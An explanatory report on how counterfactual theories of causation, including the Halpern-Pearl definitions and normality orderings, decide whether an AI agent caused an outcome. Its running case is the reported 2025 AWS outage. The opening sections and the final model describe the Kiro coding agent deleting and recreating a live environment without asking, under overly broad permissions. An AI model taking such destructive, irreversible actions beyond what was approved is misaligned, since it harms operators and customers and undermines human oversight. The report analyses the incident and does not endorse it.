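# Default worlds and the attribution of outcomes to AI agents

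## What does it mean to say that an AI system caused an outcome?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, with limited step-by-step direction from a person. When something goes wrong while an agent is working, people ask whether the agent caused it. To answer, they have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and somebody has to choose that alternative. The choice is harder for AI agents than for most tools because an agent acts within a chain of human decisions. A developer builds the agent, a deployer puts it into service and a user gives it a task, and a different decision at almost any point might have changed the result. A dispute from early 2026 over a coding agent at Amazon illustrates the problem, since the two sides seem to have agreed on much of what happened but named different causes.

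### The Kiro dispute

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to customers and also uses in its own engineering. In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an interruption in Cost Explorer, a service that customers use to track their spending. It affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro to make. To make a repair, Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers running them. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally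 require.

Amazon replied in a public post that the interruption came from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It blamed a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which someone works) and said that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts. Amazon also said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon gave much the same explanation for a separate group of incidents in March 2026.

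Part of this dispute is about facts. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in the company. It is also unclear whether Kiro asked for authorization in December. Amazon described only what the tool does by default, while a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Logs could presumably settle that question. Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem, according to the Financial Times, but The Stack noted that AWS publishes a full one for only about one incident a year.

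If the logs were released and everyone accepted them, both accounts could turn out to be true. An engineer may have had too much access, and an agent working with that access may have deleted something it should have left alone. In that case, there are at least three changes that would have prevented the outage.

- Leave the broad permissions in place, but have the agent make a smaller repair, or stop and ask.
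- Leave the agent's choice as it was, but give the engineer the narrower role that Amazon expected. The system refuses the deletion.
- Leave both as they were, but require a colleague's approval, and assume that the colleague notices the problem.

People who say the AI caused the outage are making the first comparison, and Amazon was making the second. No further fact about that day would show that either had picked the wrong one.

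Amazon said that the same issue could occur with other tools or a manual change, but this does not show that it would have occurred that day without Kiro, because a misconfigured role deletes nothing by itself. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That claim is about a general tendency, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes than engineers on average may still have caused this particular outage.

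AWS made peer review mandatory for production access only afterwards, which The Decoder thought cast doubt on the "user error" explanation. That inference seems weak, because a second reviewer would catch an engineer's careless mistakes as well as an agent's, so the new requirement is consistent with either explanation.

### Dependence and the but-for test

Claims such as "Kiro caused the outage" are claims of actual causation, meaning claims that one particular event brought about one particular outcome. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock use the example "A lightning strike caused the forest fire." By contrast, "Lightning causes fires" is a general claim, and someone could accept it while denying that lightning started this fire.

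Most modern accounts explain actual causation through counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened had something been different, such as "If she had left ten minutes earlier, she would have caught the train." The philosopher David Lewis developed the best-known theory of this kind in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that, in theories like his, whether a counterfactual is true depends on how similar possible worlds are to one another.

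The but-for test is the simplest way to turn counterfactuals into a test of causation. A factor passes if the outcome would not have occurred without it. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, running the light passes because there would have been no collision had the driver stopped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test for "cause in fact" in Anglo-American criminal law and in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The test is appealing because people care whether an act made a difference.

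This test admits too much, because nearly everything makes a difference. A president's death depended on his grandmother giving birth to his mother, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but nobody would call that birth the cause of his death. The Kiro outage depended on the agent's action and the engineer's permissions, but also on Amazon's decision to build Kiro and on somebody having created Cost Explorer. All of these factors pass the test, and it provides no way to rank them.

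In other cases the test fails to identify who or what caused the outcome. Hitchcock (2007) describes an assassin who poisons a victim's drink while a backup assassin stands ready to do it if he fails. The victim would have died even without the first assassin's act, so that act fails the test. The backup's readiness also fails, because the first assassin's poison would have killed the victim without her. The victim's decision to drink passes, but that doesn't identify the killer. The same difficulty arises with a forest fire if lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, and either alone would have been enough.

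The usual solution is to ask whether the outcome would depend on the act if the backup did nothing. In that case, whether the victim survives depends on what the first assassin does. It is hard to decide which adjustments of this kind are fair, and a definition that allows too many will count the idle backup as a cause as well. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, say that hundreds of papers propose or criticise definitions of actual causation.

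The backup case also applies to Amazon's defence. On the strongest reading of the company's remark, an engineer would have deleted the environment by hand if Kiro had not. Kiro would still be among the causes, because it would be in the same position as the first assassin. Courts reason similarly about people, holding liable the person whose act took effect and not the person whose act it pre-empted. The strong reading would matter for a separate question, whether Amazon would have fewer outages if it used fewer agents.

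### Picking out a cause, and what counts as normal

People rarely mention everything an outcome depended on. An investigator explaining why a house burned down names the frayed wire and leaves out the oxygen, though the fire needed both. Picking one or a few of the many factors and calling them the cause is known as causal selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists it as a separate problem, that of how causes differ from mere background conditions.

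Halpern and Hitchcock argue that people select causes according to what they regard as normal. In their example, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, a neighbour does not water the homeowner's flowers, and the flowers die. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been cooler or if the neighbour had watered them. Philosophers agree on these facts but disagree about whether the neighbour's omission was a cause. One view is that it depends on whether the neighbour was *supposed* to water them. A promise to do so would make watering part of the normal course of events, so the neighbour's failure would stand out, whereas without a promise people would hardly notice it. Halpern and Hitchcock represent such differences with a normality ordering, which ranks possible courses of events from more to less normal.

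They also think that once people have settled on a suitable set of variables, there is an objectively correct answer about how each depends on the others, which an experimenter could in principle test by intervening on the system. Causal judgments also depend on what counts as normal, which is partly a matter of values and context but can still be debated rationally. A lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm has to defend the assumptions about what is normal, and an opponent can give reasons to reject them.

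"Normal" covers at least three kinds of norm. A statistical norm is a standard of what is usual. For example, most people write with their right hand. A prescriptive norm is a standard of what is required, such as a company's rule that anyone off sick must provide a doctor's note. A functional norm is a standard of how a thing is meant to work. A car engine that stalls fails to meet this standard, but its failure isn't wrongdoing. People easily confuse these kinds of norm. Less than a century ago, as Halpern and Hitchcock recall, schools often forced left-handed children to write with their right hand, as though the usual way were the required one.

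All three kinds of norm turn up in the Kiro dispute, and they do not point the same way.

Amazon appealed to a functional norm when it said that Kiro requests authorization by default. According to Kiro's *Privacy and security*, commands do need the user's approval by default, but the default working mode, Autopilot, applies changes to files immediately. That page dates from August 2026, so Kiro may have behaved differently at the time of the outage. Whether the agent departed from its design by deleting an environment without asking would then depend on how it deleted the environment, which neither Amazon nor the press reports explained.

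The requirement for a second person's approval is a prescriptive norm, a rule about what should be done. If AWS normally required that approval, its absence was the departure from the norm, and an explanation of the outcome need not start with the agent or the access settings.

Engadget reported that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro. In a company where most engineers use the agent every week, its involvement in an outage may seem ordinary, and a role with too many permissions may stand out more. An outsider who has never seen software delete a live system on its own initiative will probably notice the deletion instead.

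A default world is the course of events that someone takes as normal and compares with what actually happened. It doesn't have to be the most likely course of events, or a good one. A product's default setting can be a reason for adopting one default world over another, but so can a rule or a habit. In Amazon's default world, the engineer's role has narrower permissions and Kiro behaves as it did. In the default world of those who blame the agent, the permissions stay the same and Kiro does something less drastic. Neither side stated its default world, and people seldom do.

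### Cause, blame and liability

"User error, not AI" combines the claim that a person was at fault with the claim that the agent did not cause the outcome. The second claim does not follow from the first, because causing an outcome, being to blame for it and being legally liable for it are different things.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a crash that shows the difference between causing an outcome and being to blame for it. The uncle of one of its authors braked for a yellow light, as a law-abiding driver should, and a lorry hit him from behind and broke his neck, though he recovered. Had he driven on, the lorry would presumably not have hit him, so his braking passes the but-for test. But nobody would blame him for the crash, because blame also requires something like a duty he neglected or a risk he should have seen.

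Liability is a matter of who must pay or face punishment under the law, and it does not always coincide with causation or fault. An insurer must pay for losses from a fire or flood that its policy covers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though it neither caused the losses nor did anything wrong. Under strict liability, a person who caused harm can owe compensation without having been at fault. And a person can be a but-for cause of harm, and even be at fault, without being liable, because courts also require a "proximate" cause, one whose link to the harm is not too remote or freakish. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing systems made up of several AI agents, treats duty, breach, causation and harm as separate parts of a verdict.

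Kiro's own documentation also separates who acts from who is responsible, perhaps unintentionally. It warns users against approving all of the agent's tools in advance when they work on live systems, and adds, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro."

We can say that an AI agent caused an outcome without treating it as a moral agent, a being that can understand reasons and deserve blame, just as we can say that lightning caused a fire. The but-for test does not depend on intention or understanding. Neither do some of the measures that AI researchers call "responsibility", so a program can be responsible in these senses. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides responsibility among agents according to how the outcome would have changed had each acted differently. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion* counts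 an agent as responsible if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did.

Moral agency does matter at one point in the law, when a later actor intervenes between a defendant's act and the harm. The intervention can release the defendant from liability only if the later actor is a responsible agent, among other conditions. Very young children do not qualify. If an AI agent does not qualify either, the people who deployed it cannot escape liability by pointing to its intervention. That would not settle whether the agent caused the harm.

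## How do formal theories build defaults into the definition of a cause?

Neither side in the Kiro dispute stated its default world. Formal theories of causation have to make their assumptions explicit, so they show where a default enters a causal judgment and how much the judgment depends on it. The most influential ones build on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of describing a situation with variables and equations. Early definitions of a cause relied mainly on the equations. Philosophers then found pairs of cases that have the same equations but that people judge differently, and several theorists concluded that a definition also needs some account of what is normal.

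### Structural equations

Suppose that lightning strikes a tree, an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns down. Halpern and Hitchcock describe this with three variables, each of which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- L: lightning strikes.
- MD: the arsonist drops a match.
- FF: the forest burns.

A structural equation shows how one variable depends on others. In the disjunctive model, either source of fire is enough, so the equation is FF = max(L, MD), and FF is 1 whenever L or MD is 1. In the conjunctive model, the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, so the equation is FF = min(L, MD). The Kiro outage, as described above, was conjunctive because it took both an agent that attempted the deletion and a role that allowed it.

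The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The values on the right determine the value on the left, but not the reverse, so a fire started by a campfire does not make lightning strike. To work out a counterfactual, we replace a variable's equation with a fixed value, leave the other equations alone and solve again. Theorists call this an intervention. In the disjunctive model, setting MD to 0 leaves FF at 1, because the lightning still starts the fire. Setting both L and MD to 0 makes FF 0.

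Exogenous variables represent background factors, such as the humidity or the arsonist's state of mind. A particular setting of these variables is called a context. The other variables, including L, MD and FF, are endogenous, and the context determines all their values if the model contains no feedback loops.

Only endogenous variables can be causes. The forest-fire model has no variable for oxygen or for unattended campfires, so neither can be a cause of the fire in that model, regardless of what actually happened in the forest.

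### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. The definition is relative to a model M and a context u. Let X be the candidate cause (one variable or several), x its actual value and φ the outcome. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means φ is true in that model and context, and [X ← x′] φ means φ would be true if an intervention set X to x′. In the 2005 version, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold.

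- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: We can divide the endogenous variables into two sets, Z (which includes X) and W, and find values x′ and w such that:
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With W set to w, changing X makes the outcome disappear.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for actual values. With X left as it was, the outcome still occurs, even if we change only some of W and put any of the variables in Z back to their actual values.
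- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

AC2(a) is the but-for test, except that we may adjust other variables before running it. AC2(b) limits those adjustments. AC3 removes irrelevant detail from the cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused the fire, dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

In the disjunctive forest fire, neither the lightning nor the match passes the plain but-for test. Under the definition, we can set the match variable, MD, to 0. The fire then occurs only if there is lightning, so the lightning is a cause. The same argument with the lightning variable, L, set to 0 shows that the match is also a cause.

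The backup assassin example shows why AC2(b) is needed. Let A = 1 if the first assassin poisons the drink, R = 1 if the backup is ready, B = 1 if the backup poisons the drink, and D = 1 if the victim dies. The equations are B = (1 − A) × R and D = max(A, B). The actual values are A = 1, R = 1, B = 0 and D = 1.

If we set A to 0 and do nothing else, B becomes 1 and the victim still dies. But the backup did not actually poison the drink, so we can hold B at 0 while we change A. The victim then survives, which makes the first assassin's act a cause.

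Under the same test, the backup's readiness is not a cause. It makes a difference only if the first assassin does nothing, so we set A to 0. The victim then dies if R is 1 and survives if R is 0, which satisfies AC2(a). But AC2(b) requires that the victim still die when we put B back to its actual value of 0. With A and B both at 0, nobody has poisoned the drink and the victim lives. The backup's readiness could have caused the death only through the backup's poisoning the drink, which never happened.

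The 2005 revision added the phrase "every subset W′" after a counterexample from Mark Hopkins and Pearl. In their example, one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man loads his own gun and kills a prisoner. Under the 2001 version, loading the unfired gun counted as a cause of the death, because we could imagine that the second man fired and the third did not.

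### Halpern's modified definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a simpler rule. When people argue that one person and not another caused something, he observed, they point to what actually happened. So his modified definition allows us to hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. AC1 and AC3 stay the same, and AC2 becomes:

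- AC2(aᵐ): There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and a value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

AC2(b) is now unnecessary. If X keeps its actual value and we fix other variables at theirs, nothing changes, so the outcome still occurs. The first assassin is still a cause, since the argument above held B at its actual value. The backup's readiness is still not a cause, because the first assassin did poison the drink and we can no longer suppose otherwise. The unfired gun is not a cause either, for the same reason. Deciding what is a cause also becomes easier for a computer, though the problem is still NP-complete for a single variable, which means a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

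The simplification has a drawback in the forest fire example. We can't set MD to 0 when testing whether the lightning is a cause, because the arsonist did drop the match. So neither event is a cause by itself. The two together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

In another of Halpern's examples, the choice of definition matters more. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes under every version of the definition. If it took 50, each company is a cause under the older versions, but only the two together count as a cause under the modified one. If it took 80, only A is a cause under the modified version. B is also a cause under the older versions, but only if A could have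 dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. It seems odd for B's status to depend on what A might have dumped, but it also seems odd to say that B is not a cause at all, and Halpern says it isn't clear which answer is right.

Rosenberg and Glymour describe a harder case for the modified definition in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same title. A gang leader shoots a victim, and an obedient henchman, who shoots if and only if the leader does, shoots at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim. The leader is a cause, because if he had not fired, the henchman would not have fired either. But if we stop only the henchman, the leader's shot still kills the victim, so the henchman is not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "morally intolerable". Under the 2005 definition the henchman is a cause, because we may set the leader's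 shot to 0 and leave the henchman's at 1. The same structure could arise with AI agents, for instance if one agent acts and also instructs a second agent to take the same action.

None of these definitions has won general acceptance. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions the most influential account, but notes that a universal definition has been elusive and that some theorists have stopped looking for one. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition is still used, for example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026). New definitions quickly attract criticism; *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026), for example, disputes one that Holger Andreas and Mario Günther published in 2025. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) extends the approach to systems whose equations allow more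 than one result, which could be useful for AI agents that respond differently to the same prompt.

### Same equations, different judgments

All the definitions so far share a limitation that better restrictions on W cannot remove. Hitchcock's "bogus prevention" case shows this limitation. An assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind and doesn't put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote to the coffee. The victim drinks it and survives. Did the antidote cause the victim to survive?

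Halpern and Hitchcock think most people would say no. They offer this as an intuition, without a survey, but it is hard to disagree with, since there was nothing for the antidote to counteract. Yet the victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard adds the antidote, and either is enough. The equation is

survival = max(no poison, antidote),

which is the equation of the disjunctive forest fire with different labels. The match and the antidote occupy the same place in it. A definition that looks only at the equations and the actual values must treat them alike, so if the match is a cause of the fire, the antidote is a cause of the survival. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism.

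The modified definition reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The antidote is no longer a cause by itself, but it is still part of one, along with the assassin's restraint, and the match has the same status.

The modified definition doesn't help at all in a second case. Two bodyguards want to appear to have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the drink, and the second adds poison only after the antidote is in. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the drinker dies, so every version of the definition counts the antidote as a cause of his survival. Many people resist this conclusion because the antidote also brought about the only threat to him. The equations are the same as in the backup assassin case, again with some relabelling.

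Halpern and Pearl had seen the difficulty, and their final 2005 definition lets a modeller exclude some possibilities as "far-fetched". But Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, used a case about doctors who leave a patient untreated to show that no fixed list of far-fetched possibilities would work. The same possibility can be reasonable in one situation and unreasonable in another, so the definition has to compare possibilities with the actual situation.

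### Ranking possible worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock keep the equations and add a normality ordering on worlds. A "world", in their sense, is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables, such as "lightning, no match, fire", and it need not obey the equations. They write s ⪰ t to mean that world s is at least as normal as world t.

The ordering is partial, meaning that some pairs of worlds are left incomparable. This differs from a tie, which is a judgment that two worlds are equally normal.

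We order worlds by normality, starting with the typical value of each variable. World s is more normal than world t if some variables have more typical values in s and none have less typical values. If each world is more typical in some respect, they are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them.

Halpern and Hitchcock then add one requirement to AC2(a). The world in which we change the candidate cause and the outcome disappears is the witness, and it must be at least as normal as the actual world:

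witness ⪰ actual world.

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine an event turning out differently, they change something exceptional rather than something routine. Halpern gives the example of a man who leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually bad traffic. He would have been on time if he had left at 5:20, but people blame the traffic.

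The table applies the rule to the two isomorphic cases and to a fire that needed both a match and oxygen. It treats lightning, dropped matches, poison and antidotes as atypical, and oxygen as typical.

| Candidate cause | Actual world | Witness | Is the witness at least as normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match (lightning also sufficient) | Lightning, match, fire | No lightning, no match, no fire | Yes, so the match is a cause |
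| Antidote | No poison, antidote, survival | Poison, no antidote, death | No, the worlds are incomparable, so the antidote is not a cause |
| Match (oxygen also needed) | Match, oxygen, fire | Oxygen, no match, no fire | Yes, so the match is a cause |
| Oxygen (match also needed) | Match, oxygen, fire | Match, no oxygen, no fire | No, so the oxygen is not a cause |

The verdict on the antidote depends on allowing incomparable worlds. Halpern's 2008 paper ranked every world with a number, with 0 the most normal. Coffee with neither poison nor antidote had rank 0, coffee with one of them had rank 1, and coffee with both had rank 2. Halpern concluded that the antidote was not a cause. But under this ranking the actual world (antidote only) and the witness (poison only) both have rank 1, so the witness is at least as normal as the actual world and the antidote should count as a cause. To avoid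 this, a complete ranking has to make coffee with only the antidote more normal than coffee with only the poison. Halpern and Hitchcock later said that this ordering did not seem so natural, and gave that as a reason to prefer a partial ordering.

The verdict also depends on what we take to be typical. Some readers objected that poisoning drinks is what assassins do. If poison is the default, the witness becomes more normal than the actual world, and the antidote becomes a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that poisoning is morally wrong and unusual from the victim's point of view. Their argument is reasonable, but it is about norms, so we can't settle it with the equations.

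In 2008, Halpern considered requiring a witness to be more normal than the actual result, rather than at least as normal, but rejected this stricter rule because of how it handles elections. If A beats B by six votes to five, each of A's voters should be a cause of the victory. But if all voting patterns are equally normal, no witness is more normal than the actual result, so under the stricter rule none of A's voters would be a cause.

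#### Grading causes

The ordering can also rank causes against one another. A candidate may have several witnesses, and its best witness is one that no other witness exceeds in normality. The more normal a candidate's best witness is compared with those of its rivals, the more willing people should be to call that candidate a cause. This gives a formal account of causal selection, in which people call the candidate with the most normal best witness "the" cause. It also explains why the selected cause can change with context. In a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the witness without oxygen is no longer abnormal, so oxygen becomes a good candidate for the cause of a fire.

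The account predicts that a person who breaks a rule will seem more of a cause than someone who does the same thing with permission. An experiment on people taking pens from a receptionist's desk, discussed in a later section, found this pattern.

Grading also helps when everything happens as it normally does, because the witness rule can then leave an outcome with no cause. If a gardener waters her plants as she always does, a world in which she neglects them is less normal than the actual one, so under the rule her watering is not a cause of their survival. Grading still lets us compare the candidate causes. Neglect is less strange than soil without nutrients or a sun that doesn't shine, so her watering ranks above the nutrients and the sunshine as a cause.

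#### When the witness breaks an equation

In the example of the two scheming bodyguards, if poison and antidote are both atypical, the antidote still counts as a cause, because the witness (poison, no antidote) contains fewer atypical things than the actual world (poison and antidote). Halpern and Hitchcock answer that typicality also applies to the way one variable depends on another. In the witness, the second bodyguard commits murder by poisoning a drink that has no antidote, which is less typical than his actual policy of poisoning only a protected drink. The two worlds are then incomparable, so the antidote is no longer a cause.

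Rosenberg and Glymour show that this answer creates a problem in the literature's standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw is a cause because we can hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. But the witness is then a world in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy throws and misses despite his perfect aim. If a departure from how things work makes a world abnormal, this witness should fail as well, and Suzy's throw is no longer a cause. Halpern replied in his book that such a world does not seem so abnormal, which Rosenberg and Glymour compare to arguing, "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p".

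Rosenberg and Glymour have a point, but it counts mainly against combining the ranking with the modified definition. The 2005 definition, which Halpern and Hitchcock use, also permits a witness in which neither child throws, and there is nothing strange about that. So the modified definition, which handles Suzy best without defaults, has the most trouble once we add them. Rosenberg and Glymour conclude that the successive versions of normality in Halpern's book are ad hoc corrections, and they hope that courts never adopt the theory.

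### Other ways of using defaults

Halpern and Hitchcock use the equations to determine which counterfactuals are true, and the ranking only to decide which of those matter for a causal judgment. In the bogus prevention case, everyone can agree that the victim would have died if there had been poison and no antidote. People who disagree about the cause disagree about whether that possibility is worth considering.

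The philosophers Peter Menzies and Franz Huber bring in normality earlier, to help decide which counterfactuals are true. In terms of Lewis's theory, normality helps determine which possible worlds count as most similar to the actual one. In *Structural Equations and Beyond*, Huber (2013) presents his account as a way to unify counterfactuals and defaults, which others treat as separate ingredients.

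On Halpern and Hitchcock's view, two people who accept the same equations agree about everything that would have happened if events had gone differently, and any remaining disagreement is about norms. If normality helps determine counterfactuals, these two kinds of disagreement are harder to separate. Two people with different views of how an AI agent normally behaves could, for that reason, disagree about what would have happened if it had not deleted a system.

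Other theories take the default to be what a system does when nothing disturbs it. The classic example is from Newtonian mechanics, where a body left alone keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction, and only a departure from that motion needs a cause. Tim Maudlin, Menzies and Hitchcock have each developed this idea in a different way. Its appeal is that the default comes from physics rather than from anyone's opinion of what is proper. The idea is harder to apply to an AI agent, which might sit idle if left alone or might carry on with its task.

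Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, uses defaults to determine when the plain but-for test is reliable. He divides the values of variables into default and deviant ones. A network of variables linking a candidate cause to an outcome is "self-contained" if, roughly, no variable in it takes a deviant value unless an earlier one does. In a self-contained network, he argues, people's judgments closely follow the but-for test. In bogus prevention, if the bodyguard does nothing, the victim goes on living, which is the default. The network is self-contained and the victim's survival does not depend on the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. The same reasoning gives the same verdict for the scheming bodyguards. In the backup assassin case, if the first assassin does nothing, the backup poisons the drink, which is a deviant event. The network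 is not self-contained, so the but-for test can fail and a more elaborate theory is needed.

Hitchcock suspects that people's judgments about causes do not rest on a single coherent concept, and that several factors pull those judgments in different directions. He does not claim to have found the true definition of a cause.

Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, argued that the most philosophically interesting fault of the structural-equation approach was its failure to distinguish a system's default states from deviant ones, which depart from the default. In his own theory, we look for dependence in a simplified version of the situation, in which fewer things depart from their defaults. Hitchcock (2009), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, responded with six counterexamples. Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, still uses the distinction in rules for following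 the effects of an event. We may trace either all and only the deviant consequences or all the potential consequences, deviant or not.

### Adding a variable instead

Bogus prevention also has a solution that uses no defaults, which Halpern and Hitchcock describe in a footnote as arguably preferable to their own. A is now 1 if the assassin adds poison, B is 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS is 1 if the victim survives. The solution adds a variable PN, which is 1 if the antidote neutralises poison. The equations become PN = A × B and VS = max(1 − A, PN).

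There was no poison, so PN is 0. The antidote matters only if we imagine that the assassin added poison. AC2(b) then requires that the victim survive even when we set PN back to 0, and he doesn't. Like the backup assassin's readiness, the antidote doesn't count as a cause, because it could have caused the outcome only through an event that never took place. Under the modified definition, the antidote is no longer even part of a cause.

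The added variable and the ranking give the same result for the bodyguard but different results for the assassin. The assassin's restraint is a cause of the victim's survival with the added variable, but not with the ranking, which rules it out along with the antidote because the two have the same witness. The added variable can't replace defaults everywhere, since it doesn't help in the case of the two scheming bodyguards, where the antidote does neutralise poison.

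Still, its success suggests that the two isomorphic cases looked alike partly because the first model left something out. Both sources of fire were active in the forest, while the coffee contained no poison for the antidote to neutralise, and the three original variables could not represent that difference. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, made a similar argument about a range of counterexamples to the Halpern-Pearl definition. In each case, two stories fit the same description but people have different intuitions about them, and extra variables can distinguish the two. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, criticises the argument that structural equations need a normality ordering at all. A later section of this report discusses a broader case against defaults by the philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer.

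But adding variables still requires judgment. Halpern and Hitchcock argued in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2010) that the choice of variables is partly subjective, and that the equations are objective only once that choice has been made. After a serious road accident, a traffic engineer may point to the design of the road, an educator to poor driver training, and a psychologist to the driver's recent break-up. Each would include different variables, and each could be right about how those variables are related.

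Adding one variable to the forest fire model can change which events count as causes. The new variable is 1 if the match burns the forest without any help from lightning, and the forest now burns if lightning strikes or if this variable is 1. Under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition, the lightning is then the only cause, and the arsonist's match is not even part of one. Halpern considers this a feature, because anyone who builds such a model has shown that they care only about whether the fire was due to lightning. A lawyer defending the arsonist could use this model, and because all its equations are true, the prosecutor would have to argue that it was the wrong model for deciding what the arsonist had done.

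## How far can the verdict on an AI agent change when only the default changes?

We can model a simplified version of the Kiro outage with one equation and two candidate causes, the agent's act and the permissions it worked with. If we keep the equation and the facts fixed and change only the default values, we can reach every possible verdict on what caused the outage: the agent's act alone, the permissions alone, both, or neither.

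### One equation, four verdicts

Let P be 1 if the permissions are too broad, so that the system will carry out a deletion, and 0 if they are narrow. Let A be 1 if the agent tries to delete the environment without asking, and 0 if it asks first. O is 1 if there is an outage. The equation is

O = min(P, A),

so an outage takes both. In fact P and A are both 1. Changing either to 0 prevents the outage, which makes both of them actual causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition before we bring in defaults.

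If we write each world as (P, A, O), the actual world is (1, 1, 1), and there are two witnesses:

- For the agent's act, (1, 0, 0). The permissions are still too broad, but the agent asks and nobody approves the deletion.
- For the permissions, (0, 1, 0). The agent tries to delete the environment without asking, and the system refuses.

Under the rule that Halpern and Hitchcock add, a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. Suppose broad permissions and asking first are the defaults. The witness for the agent's act replaces an atypical act (deleting without asking) with a typical one and leaves the permissions unchanged. This makes it more normal than the actual world, so the agent's act is a cause. The permissions are not a cause, because their witness replaces typical permissions with atypical ones and is therefore less normal than the actual world. The same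 reasoning gives the other three rows.

| Default permissions | Default conduct of the agent | Witness for the agent's act (1, 0, 0) | Witness for the permissions (0, 1, 0) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Asks first | More normal | Less normal | Only the agent's act is a cause |
| Narrow | Deletes without asking | Less normal | More normal | Only the permissions are a cause |
| Narrow | Asks first | More normal | More normal | Both are causes |
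| Broad | Deletes without asking | Less normal | Less normal | Neither is a cause |

The equation and the actual events are the same in every row. O has no default because it follows the equation in all three worlds. Treating "no outage" as typical would not change any verdict, since the witnesses that are currently less normal than the actual world would become incomparable with it and would still fail.

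All four rows could describe the same company. Suppose its rules require narrow permissions and tell agents to ask before deleting anything, but people there ignore both rules most weeks. Someone who judges both factors by the rules gets the third row, and someone who judges both by usual practice gets the fourth. Judging the agent by the rules and the permissions by practice gives the first row, and doing the reverse gives the second. People who choose different rows could still agree on what the rules are and how often anyone follows them.

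In this model, the verdict on each factor depends only on that factor's own default. The witness for the agent's act leaves the permissions as they were, so that comparison is the same whether or not broad permissions are normal. This is a problem for the claim "user error, not AI". Amazon's evidence that the role was misconfigured is a reason to count the permissions as a cause, but not a reason to stop counting the agent's act. For that, deleting an environment unprompted would have to be normal for the agent, and Amazon's remark that Kiro requests authorization by default suggests that this isn't normal.

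A factor that fails the original definition of a cause, such as the colour of the engineer's chair, can't become one through a change of default. Halpern and Hitchcock keep every requirement of that definition and add one, so their ordering can only rule out candidates.

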